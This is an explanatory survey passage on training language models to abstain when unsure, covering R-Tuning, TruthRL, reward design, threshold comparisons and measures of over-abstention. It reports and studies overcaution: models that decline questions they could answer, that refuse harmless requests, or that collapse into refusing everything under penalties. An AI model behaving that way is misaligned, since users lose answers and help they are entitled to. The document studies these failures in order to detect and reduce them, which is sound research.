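Unanswerable questions are the same for every model, but a question that one model can't answer may be easy for another. Training a model to abstain when it lacks knowledge therefore requires examples made for that model. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, introduced an influential way to make them:

1. The model answers every question in a training set once.
2. A comparison with the reference answers sorts the questions into those it got right and those it got wrong.
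3. The researchers add "I am sure" to the reference answers in the first group and "I am unsure" to those in the second.
4. They finetune the model to imitate the resulting examples.

A variant replaces the reference answers in the second group with an expression of uncertainty. Later studies often use this variant, with "I don't know" as the replacement.

The original tests used LLaMA models with up to 13 billion parameters, which are now long outdated. Models finetuned on the labelled examples were usually better at ranking right answers above wrong ones than models finetuned in the ordinary way. The 13-billion-parameter model had a large advantage on exam questions (an average precision of 68.9 against 51.9), but the 7-billion-parameter model did worse than its ordinarily finetuned counterpart on one set of unfamiliar topics.

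The labelling rule also sets a confidence threshold for answering, even if the builder doesn't intend one. If each label is based on one attempt, a question the model gets right 60% of the time has a 40% chance of being labelled "unsure". A model that learns these frequencies and picks the more likely label will say it is unsure when its chance of being right is below about 50%. If the builder instead samples 256 answers and writes "I don't know" only when all are wrong, the examples train the model to answer even when it is very unlikely to be right.

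The labels also become outdated during finetuning, because they record what the model could answer beforehand, and training can teach it new facts or damage its recall of old ones. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) added fixed labels of this kind to a reinforcement-learning method that already rewarded abstention, and the average net score fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the labels becoming outdated, but did not test this by refreshing them.

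### Does abstention carry over to new tasks?

Wen and colleagues report disagreement over whether such finetuning teaches a general ability to abstain. Zhang and colleagues trained models on five datasets together, saw better rankings on a sixth, and concluded that abstention is a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found that abstention finetuning generalised poorly across subjects and models.

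Later results suggest that the habit of abstaining transfers to new tasks more easily than the judgement of when to abstain. Wei and colleagues applied the "I don't know" form of R-Tuning to a set of factual questions called CRAG, then tested the model on GSM8K, a set of maths problems. It abstained on 91.3% of the problems and got 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% right before finetuning. Some of these abstentions may have been justified, because ordinary finetuning on the same factual questions also cut maths accuracy, to 16.3%. But the method could also leave a model abstaining too rarely. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, a Llama model with retrieved documents abstained on only about 17% of questions and got 68% wrong.

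Reinforcement learning did better in the same GSM8K test. After TruthRL training on CRAG, the model got 84.6% of the maths problems right, abstained on 2.7% and got 12.7% wrong, down from 16.3%.

Shi and colleagues found that training a model to abstain on unanswerable maths problems also made it abstain on factual questions. When these problems made up 10% of the training mix, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, compared with 9% after ordinary reinforcement learning. However, all their answerable test questions were maths problems, so the model may be declining nearly every factual question, including those it could answer.

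### Three rewards instead of two

TruthRL gives a right answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. It uses a common algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of responses to the same question and gives each one an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

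Suppose a model responds to a question five times, abstaining twice and giving three wrong answers. Under a two-valued reward, with +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, all five responses earn −1. Each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. Under TruthRL's reward, the two abstentions earn 0 and the three wrong answers earn −1. Subtracting the mean of −0.6 and dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.49 gives each abstention an advantage of about +1.22 and each wrong answer about −0.82. The model becomes more likely to abstain on this question.

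Now suppose the model gives two right answers, one wrong answer and two abstentions. The mean reward is 0.2, so the abstentions have a slightly negative advantage, and training pushes the model towards answering. In general, the three-valued reward favours abstaining when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group. This is Chow's rule with L = 1, with p estimated from the group's answers. The estimate stays current because the model produces new samples throughout training. Under the two-valued reward, abstentions get the same negative advantage as errors if the group contains even one right answer.

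Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG and tested them on it and three other sets of factual questions. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 59% |
| Two-valued reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 48% |
| Three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 30% |

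*Abstentions and risk calculated from the published rates.*

Training with TruthRL produced about 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions than training with the two-valued reward, which is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.27. The two-valued reward did more harm when the model had no retrieved documents. On CRAG, it eliminated the model's abstentions, which had been about 15% of responses, and replaced most of them with errors. Right answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and wrong ones by 12.7.

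### Changing the reward for abstaining

The reward for abstaining should let a developer choose how cautious the model becomes. With +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for an abstention, answering has the higher expected reward when p, the probability that the answer is right, is above (1 + r)/2. Setting r to −0.5 gives a threshold of 0.25, and setting it to 0.5 gives 0.75.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied r for two small models on multiple-choice medical questions. Wei and colleagues tried three values of r on CRAG with Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how often each model abstained.

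| Abstention reward r | Implied threshold | Granite 3.3 2B, medical | Qwen3 4B, medical | Llama 3.1 8B, CRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 15.4% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 6.5% | not tested |
| 0 | 0.5 | 78% | 16% | 24.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 41% | not tested |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | not tested | not tested | 33.7% |

Granite may have jumped because it couldn't tell its good answers from its bad ones. It got about 47% of the medical questions right when it had to answer. A model that can't tell the difference should answer everything below that threshold and nothing above it, and Granite came close to doing so. Qwen3 got 67.5% right and changed more gradually. But Jha and colleagues used only about 100 test questions, so differences of several points could be noise.

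The reward had no such effect on open-ended maths. With r at −0.25, Granite never abstained, because it produced "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it. The researchers then finetuned it on examples in which a random 30% of answers were "I don't know", before starting reinforcement learning with r at −0.5. This model abstained on 39% of problems and got 35% right and 26% wrong, while the version that never abstained got 66% right and 34% wrong. The extra step would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer did nearly four times as much harm as a right one did good.

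### Does training beat a threshold?

None of these results shows that abstention training leads to better decisions about when to answer than a confidence threshold would. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from R-Tuning's) shows why the usual scores, error share and accuracy, can't settle this. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first has the lower error share (0.05% of all questions against 8%), and the second has the higher accuracy (72% against 4.95%). As with Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon, neither score shows which model is better at choosing what to answer, because the second might match the first if it answered only the 5% of questions where it is most confident.

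The solution is to compare the two at *matched coverage*. An abstention-trained model answers some fixed share of the questions. The researchers set the threshold for selective answering so that it answers the same share, then compare the risks. They also split the risk into two parts. Let r₀ be the share of all questions that the original model gets wrong when it answers everything, and c the coverage. Then

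risk = r₀/c − A − D(1 − c)/c.

A, which measures improvement in answering, is the number of wrong answers that training turned right minus the number of right answers it turned wrong, all divided by the number of questions answered. D, which measures improvement in choosing what to withhold, is the share of questions the trained model declined to answer that the original model would have got wrong.

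Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong. It withholds 40 answers, 32 of which were wrong, so D is 0.8. The remaining 60 answers include 18 errors, a risk of 30%. If training also corrects 6 of those errors, A is 0.1 and the risk falls to 20%, even though the model is no better at choosing which answers to withhold.

Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL with selective answering by the original models on three sets of short factual questions. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1). Of the answers that selective answering withheld, 59.5% were wrong when it used token log-probability, 74.8% with P(True) and 84.6% with semantic entropy. TruthRL's figure was 84.3%, so selective answering with semantic entropy identified answers to withhold about as well as TruthRL did. TruthRL still had lower risk on average, because training had also improved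 its answers.

This suggested training the model only for accuracy, with the two-valued reward, and using a threshold to decide when it abstains. The table gives the average risk over the nine combinations of model and question set. Each row gives the risk at the coverage of the trained method it names. UCPO is another reinforcement-learning method, which adjusts the credit for abstaining during training.

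| Method | Its own risk | Original model, semantic entropy | Original model, probe | Accuracy-trained model, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL (r = 0) | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a threshold on a model with no extra training. TruthRL came much closer to accuracy training plus a probe. Compared with TruthRL's versions with r at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, accuracy training plus a probe had 1.5 points lower risk on average, but it had lower risk in only 17 of 27 comparisons. Those comparisons are not fully independent, since they cover the same nine combinations three times. The whole advantage came from Qwen3, where the probe's risk was 5.05 points lower. On the other two models, it was 0.3 points higher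 on average. The evidence suggests that TruthRL and accuracy training plus a probe have roughly equal risk on these questions.

The threshold has a clearer advantage in controlling coverage. In eight of the nine combinations, TruthRL's coverage varied by less than 5 points across the three abstention rewards, although their implied thresholds run from 0.25 to 0.75. In a wider trial on Qwen2.5, the model answered nearly everything at r = −1. Its coverage dropped sharply at −0.9, where the implied threshold is only 0.05, and changed little as r rose further. One possible reason is that when all sampled responses to a question are abstentions, their rewards are equal and their advantages are 0, so those samples don't train the model to start answering again.

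This conflicts with the results of Jha and colleagues and of Wei and colleagues, whose models did respond to the reward. Their tests used multiple-choice questions or retrieved documents, and Zhang and colleagues used neither. It isn't clear whether that explains the difference. A builder who trains with an abstention reward should measure coverage instead of inferring it from the reward.

Accuracy training also has a drawback for selective answering, because it often made log-probability, P(True) and semantic entropy worse at ranking answers, especially for Llama. A probe was less affected because the researchers refitted it to the trained model, and a builder should do the same after each round of training. A builder can also put a threshold on an abstention-trained model. On Qwen3, adding a probe to TruthRL sometimes gave lower risk than the accuracy-trained model at low coverage. But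 the threshold can only reduce coverage, since the model gives no answer to the questions it has already declined.

The comparison may not hold for larger models or longer answers. Each model was also trained and tested on the same set of questions, so the results don't show which approach works better when users ask something different. None of the questions were unanswerable. Semantic entropy was close to chance at spotting unanswerable questions in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, so a builder who expects many of them may still need to include some in training, even if a threshold works for the rest.

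## Over-abstention: how to detect and reduce it

A model *over-abstains* when it declines questions it would have answered correctly or harmless requests it should have fulfilled. Training can cause both kinds of error. An "I don't know" looks the same whether or not the model would have answered correctly.

### The forced-answer test

To find out how many correct answers a model loses by abstaining, a builder can make it answer the questions it declined and count the correct ones. Kalai and colleagues ran two models on SimpleQA with no scoring rule in the prompt, then again with an instruction to guess when unsure.

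| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

With the instruction, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions per hundred and got a net 5.8 more right. That is about 9% of the extra answers, so abstaining was on average the better choice at any correctness threshold t above 0.09, or any penalty above about 0.10. At a penalty of 1, the extra answers would have lowered its score by 50 points per hundred questions. Most of GPT-5-mini's abstentions were therefore justified. o4-mini gained nothing from guessing because it was already answering almost everything.

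The same 5.8 right answers look like a larger loss as a share of all those GPT-5-mini could give. It got 21.8% right when it guessed, so its abstentions gave up about 27% of its possible right answers. A builder should look at both percentages, since most of a model's abstentions can be justified even when they give up many right answers.

The model may also have been very likely to be right on a few of the questions, even if only 9% of its forced answers were right overall. To find these questions, a builder can score the forced answers with a confidence estimator and check whether those scoring above t are right often enough to have been worth giving.

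If a question has only a few possible answers, a model can also get it right by guessing. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that when researchers removed the "Unknown" option from questions that models had declined, the models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers attribute these abstentions to bias rather than inability, but whether they were mistakes depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point, answering would gain an average of 0.32 points per question at a penalty of 1 and lose 0.36 at a penalty of 3.

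Asking the model why it abstained can't replace this test. The same models' explanations attributed 95% to 100% of these abstentions to the questions being unanswerable. The wording of an abstention doesn't help much either. In a small sample of 44 abstentions by penalty-trained models, *Honesty over Accuracy* found similar wording whether the abstention avoided an error or was on a question that models trained with lower penalties often answered correctly.

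### Over-abstention after honesty tuning

*Honesty tuning* trains a model to abstain on questions whose answers it doesn't know. An early study, *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), measured how often this training also makes a model decline questions it can answer. The researchers sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question from Llama 2 7B Chat and labelled a question as known only if all ten were correct. They then finetuned the model to give one of its correct answers to known questions and to decline the rest.

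Before finetuning, the model answered 45% of the test questions correctly ten times out of ten. After finetuning, it declined 43% of those, or 19% of all test questions. Only a very high penalty for wrong answers could justify declining questions it had answered so reliably.

The training labels were one cause of the over-abstention. A question that the model answered correctly nine times out of ten was still labeled "I don't know", and "I don't know" labels made up more than half of the data. Requiring fewer right answers for a "known" label led the finetuned model to answer more questions correctly but make fewer justified abstentions. Labels based on another model's knowledge caused more over-abstention. The model declined 61% of the questions it knew when it was trained on labels made for Mistral 7B, and 81% when it was trained on labels made for Baichuan 2 7B.

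Conflicting training labels may also cause over-abstention. Suppose a model knows the birthplace of one minor composer but not of another. The two questions are almost identical, but one is labeled with a city and the other with "I don't know". Unless the model has a clear internal signal of which composer it knows about, training on each question pushes it toward the wrong response to the other. "I don't know" has an advantage because it is the label for every unknown question, while the correct answers differ from question to question.

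More recently, *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) found the same problem. It tested models on questions about the game Minecraft, 700 with answers in the documents the models could search and 300 about features added later. Two models finetuned with Trust-Align, a 2025 method that teaches refusal when documents don't support an answer, attempted only about 43% of the answerable questions. Without this training, the same models correctly answered 43% and 52% of the questions that the finetuned versions declined. Abstaining on those questions would improve the average score only if the penalty for a wrong answer were above about 0.8 for the first model and 1.1 for the second.

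Models without such finetuning usually attempted to answer much more often. With one round of document search, all but one of the 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting attempted at least 92% of the answerable questions. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned off, attempted 79%. Turning reasoning on raised its attempt rate to 96% and its accuracy from 57% to 70%, so roughly three-quarters of the extra attempts were right. However, it also reduced the share of unanswerable questions on which the model correctly abstained from 88% to 74%.

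### Preference pairs and low-rank finetuning

Preference training can teach a model that "I don't know" is a bad response to a question it can answer, whereas ordinary finetuning only shows it which response to imitate. Cheng and colleagues used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They marked a right answer as preferable to "I don't know" for known questions, and "I don't know" as preferable to one of the model's wrong answers for unknown questions.

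The table shows the results on TriviaQA, which supplied the training questions, and on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries that the model was not trained on. An abstention is justified if the model failed to answer the question correctly in all ten attempts.

| Method | TriviaQA: right | TriviaQA: justified abstentions | Natural Questions: right | Natural Questions: justified abstentions |
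|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.4% | 29.6% | 19.8% | 41.7% |
| Supervised finetuning | 28.6% | 46.2% | 15.9% | 54.0% |
| DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 20.9% | 45.6% |

DPO did better than the prompt on all four measures. Compared with supervised finetuning, it recovered many correct answers but lost some justified abstentions. The combined share of correct answers and justified abstentions rose from 74.8% to 77.9% on TriviaQA but fell from 69.9% to 66.5% on Natural Questions. DPO may therefore have made the model more willing to answer in general, without making it much better at judging unfamiliar questions.

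Low-rank finetuning, or LoRA, limits how much training can change the model. It freezes each original weight matrix and learns an update that is the product of two much thinner matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an update of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Wen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Brahman and colleagues in which fully finetuned models over-refused and lost general abilities, while LoRA reduced both problems and improved abstention. LoRA takes relatively little compute to try, but a builder should still run the forced-answer test afterwards, because even a small update can teach a model to abstain too often.

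### How penalties can silence a model

Reinforcement learning can cause a more extreme failure, in which a model learns to decline every question. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen when training penalises wrong answers.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its training questions and a 20% chance on the other half. With a penalty of 4.5 for each wrong answer, the threshold is about 0.82, so the model should answer only the easier half, for an average score of about 0.23. Answering everything scores about −1.48, and declining everything scores 0. A model that drifts from answering everything to declining everything therefore earns a steadily rising reward, so a collapse in coverage can look like improvement in the training curve. Che and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the average reward approaches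 zero roughly in proportion to 1/time.

The model stops answering easier questions because it uses the same weights for every question. If it could adjust its decision on each question separately, it would end up close to Chow's rule. But an update that makes it less likely to answer hard questions also makes it less likely to answer easy ones, and when answering everything loses points on average, the hard questions have the larger effect on the updates.

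Developers usually add a term to the reward that should prevent this kind of drift. It penalises the model in proportion to its *KL divergence* from the original model, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Let P be the model's probability of answering a question, v the log-odds ln(P/(1 − P)), and v₀ the original model's log-odds. Let m be the expected score from answering, and β the strength of the KL term. The training signal on v is then

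P(1 − P) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

The reward contributes m, and the KL term contributes the pull back towards the original v₀. Both are multiplied by P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 attempts, so both get smaller as the model stops answering.

The KL term also penalizes complete abstention only slightly. If the original model answers 88% of the time, the divergence of a model that never answers from the original is ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. With β at 0.001, the penalty is about 0.002 points per question, far less than the 1.48 points the model loses by answering everything. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would make the penalty grow without limit as the probability of answering, P, approaches zero, but this is not the standard method.

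### Why the threshold can move to one half

Some algorithms also change the effective penalty. GRPO does this by dividing each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group of G responses has one answer and G − 1 abstentions. The answer's advantage is then +√(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. In a group of eight, a wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9.

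If the answer is right with probability q, its average advantage is (2q − 1)√(G − 1), which is positive whenever q is above 1/2. So once answers become rare, the learned threshold moves to 1/2. With a penalty of 4.5, the model would learn to answer questions it has a 50% to 82% chance of getting right, although it should decline them under the stated rule. This may partly explain why changing the abstention reward had so little effect on TruthRL's coverage in some tests.

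Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) also report in *Honesty Is a Race* that dividing by the standard deviation moves the threshold. Subtracting the group mean without dividing avoids this shift but doesn't prevent the collapse. Discarding groups in which every response is an abstention doesn't prevent it either, because the expected reward signal per sampled response stays the same.

### The collapse in real models

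Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B three times on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, using an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They tracked 500 separate questions that the model could usually answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less, and by step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had learned to abstain on questions it could still answer correctly.

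In a control, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the KL term. The median stayed at 1.000 in all three runs, which strongly suggests that the penalties on hard questions had made the model stop answering the easy ones.

A 7-billion-parameter version was trained only once. Before training, when it had the option to abstain, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. Its chance of answering collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,300 and 7,900, it recovered to a median of 1.0 but an average of only 0.65. A collapse can therefore be temporary, but few developers would keep training for thousands of steps in the hope of a recovery.

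The proof has three main conditions: answering everything must lose points on average, abstention must be an action the model chooses during training, and the decisions must depend on a shared internal score with a limited range. An extended version covers models that also learn better answers, but it assumes that answers and refusals use separate parameters. Che and colleagues state that this version does not cover ordinary Transformers, the design behind most language models. The collapse still occurred in their experiments with ordinary Transformers, but the model had to choose between two designated first tokens, one for answering and one for refusing. They did not test freely worded refusals or other model families.

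TruthRL's success is consistent with the theory. TruthRL used a penalty of 1, so a shift to a threshold of 1/2 would change nothing, and its training questions may not have met the first condition. A builder can check that condition before training by making the model answer every training question and calculating its average score. If the average is negative, a lower penalty or a larger share of easy questions would reduce the risk.

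Bottman and Oblomkov found related behaviour in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on school maths. When the penalty was high, the model abstained even on problems it had always solved. They suggest rewarding attempts generously until the model improves, then switching to the intended rewards. They tried this on a logic task that rewarded one verdict without proof and the other only with valid evidence. The model trained in two stages still gave the second verdict in at least 67% of the cases that called for it, compared with at most 47% for training with the intended rewards from the start. They did not report testing the two-stage method on abstention.

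### Training on confidence reports

Another remedy is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1, which the builder can use to decide which questions the system should answer. In 2025, Damani and colleagues proposed a reward for this kind of training that combines correctness with the *Brier score*, which penalises the squared gap between the reported confidence and the result (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if it is wrong).

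Let q be the probability that the answer is right. The result counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on c, and it is smallest when c = q. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.5, and 0.30 for reporting 1. A scoring rule is called *strictly proper* when only the honest report is optimal, as it is here.

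The Brier score alone could encourage bad answers, though. A model that honestly reports its probability q of being right still has an expected penalty of q(1 − q), which is 0.21 at q = 0.3 but zero at q = 0. So the model could improve its score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence. Che and colleagues prove that adding a reward of more than 1 point for a right answer removes this incentive at every value of q, and they used a reward of 2 points.

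This training raised coverage, whereas penalties had lowered it. In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The single 7-billion-parameter run ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. But the confidence came from a probe on the model's hidden state, and the researchers did not test confidence the model states in words. The evidence therefore supports a method close to accuracy training plus a probe.

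### Refusals of harmless requests

*Refusal tuning* trains a model to decline harmful requests, but can also make it decline harmless ones that resemble them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine programming question whose wording might suggest violence. The forced-answer test doesn't show whether such a refusal is a mistake, because someone has to judge whether the request is harmless.

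XSTest, an early test from 2023, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe requests and 200 unsafe ones. The unsafe prompts matter because a model that never refuses would get a perfect score on the safe ones. Researchers still use it, for example in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026). *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) combines XSTest's safe prompts with 962 from OR-Bench, which covers ten sensitive categories, and counts both direct and indirect refusals.

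*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets and found that the classic over-refusal tests are close to saturated, which makes them too easy to tell many models apart. The models still refused about 11% of the harmless and controversial prompts combined, a rate inferred from the number of repeat samples the researchers took. Some refusals of controversial prompts may have been reasonable, so this figure may overstate over-refusal.

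There is little evidence that honesty tuning and refusal tuning make each other's over-abstention worse. Wen and colleagues discuss both problems but cite no experiment that applies one kind of tuning and measures the other kind of over-abstention. Cheng and colleagues found that one finetuned version of Llama 2 70B Chat wrongly declined many questions it knew the answers to. They speculated that the model's earlier alignment training was responsible but didn't test this. A builder can test for a link by running both the forced-answer test and a set of harmless requests before and after each kind of training.

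One remedy is to limit the number of safety examples in a model's training. According to Wen and colleagues, Bianchi and colleagues found in 2024 that adding a few reduced harmful responses without reducing the model's general abilities, while adding too many made it overly defensive. Another remedy is to train on helpful responses to harmless prompts that look dangerous. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a dataset with 18 types of such prompts, including those that involve words with two meanings, figures of speech, fiction and historical discussion.

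*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses harmless prompts that resemble attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. An 8-billion-parameter model refused these in 17.5% of samples. The researchers sampled four responses to each prompt, kept the prompt if at least one response was not a refusal, and trained the model on such a response. This kept 91% of the prompts. If refusals were spread evenly across prompts, almost every prompt would have passed, so the model must have refused some prompts nearly every time. The filter removes those prompts, where the model most needs correction. The dataset in *Safety for Whom?* has a similar weakness because it omits prompts for which the model being trained produced no acceptable answer. For these prompts, a builder could use answers written by people or by another model.
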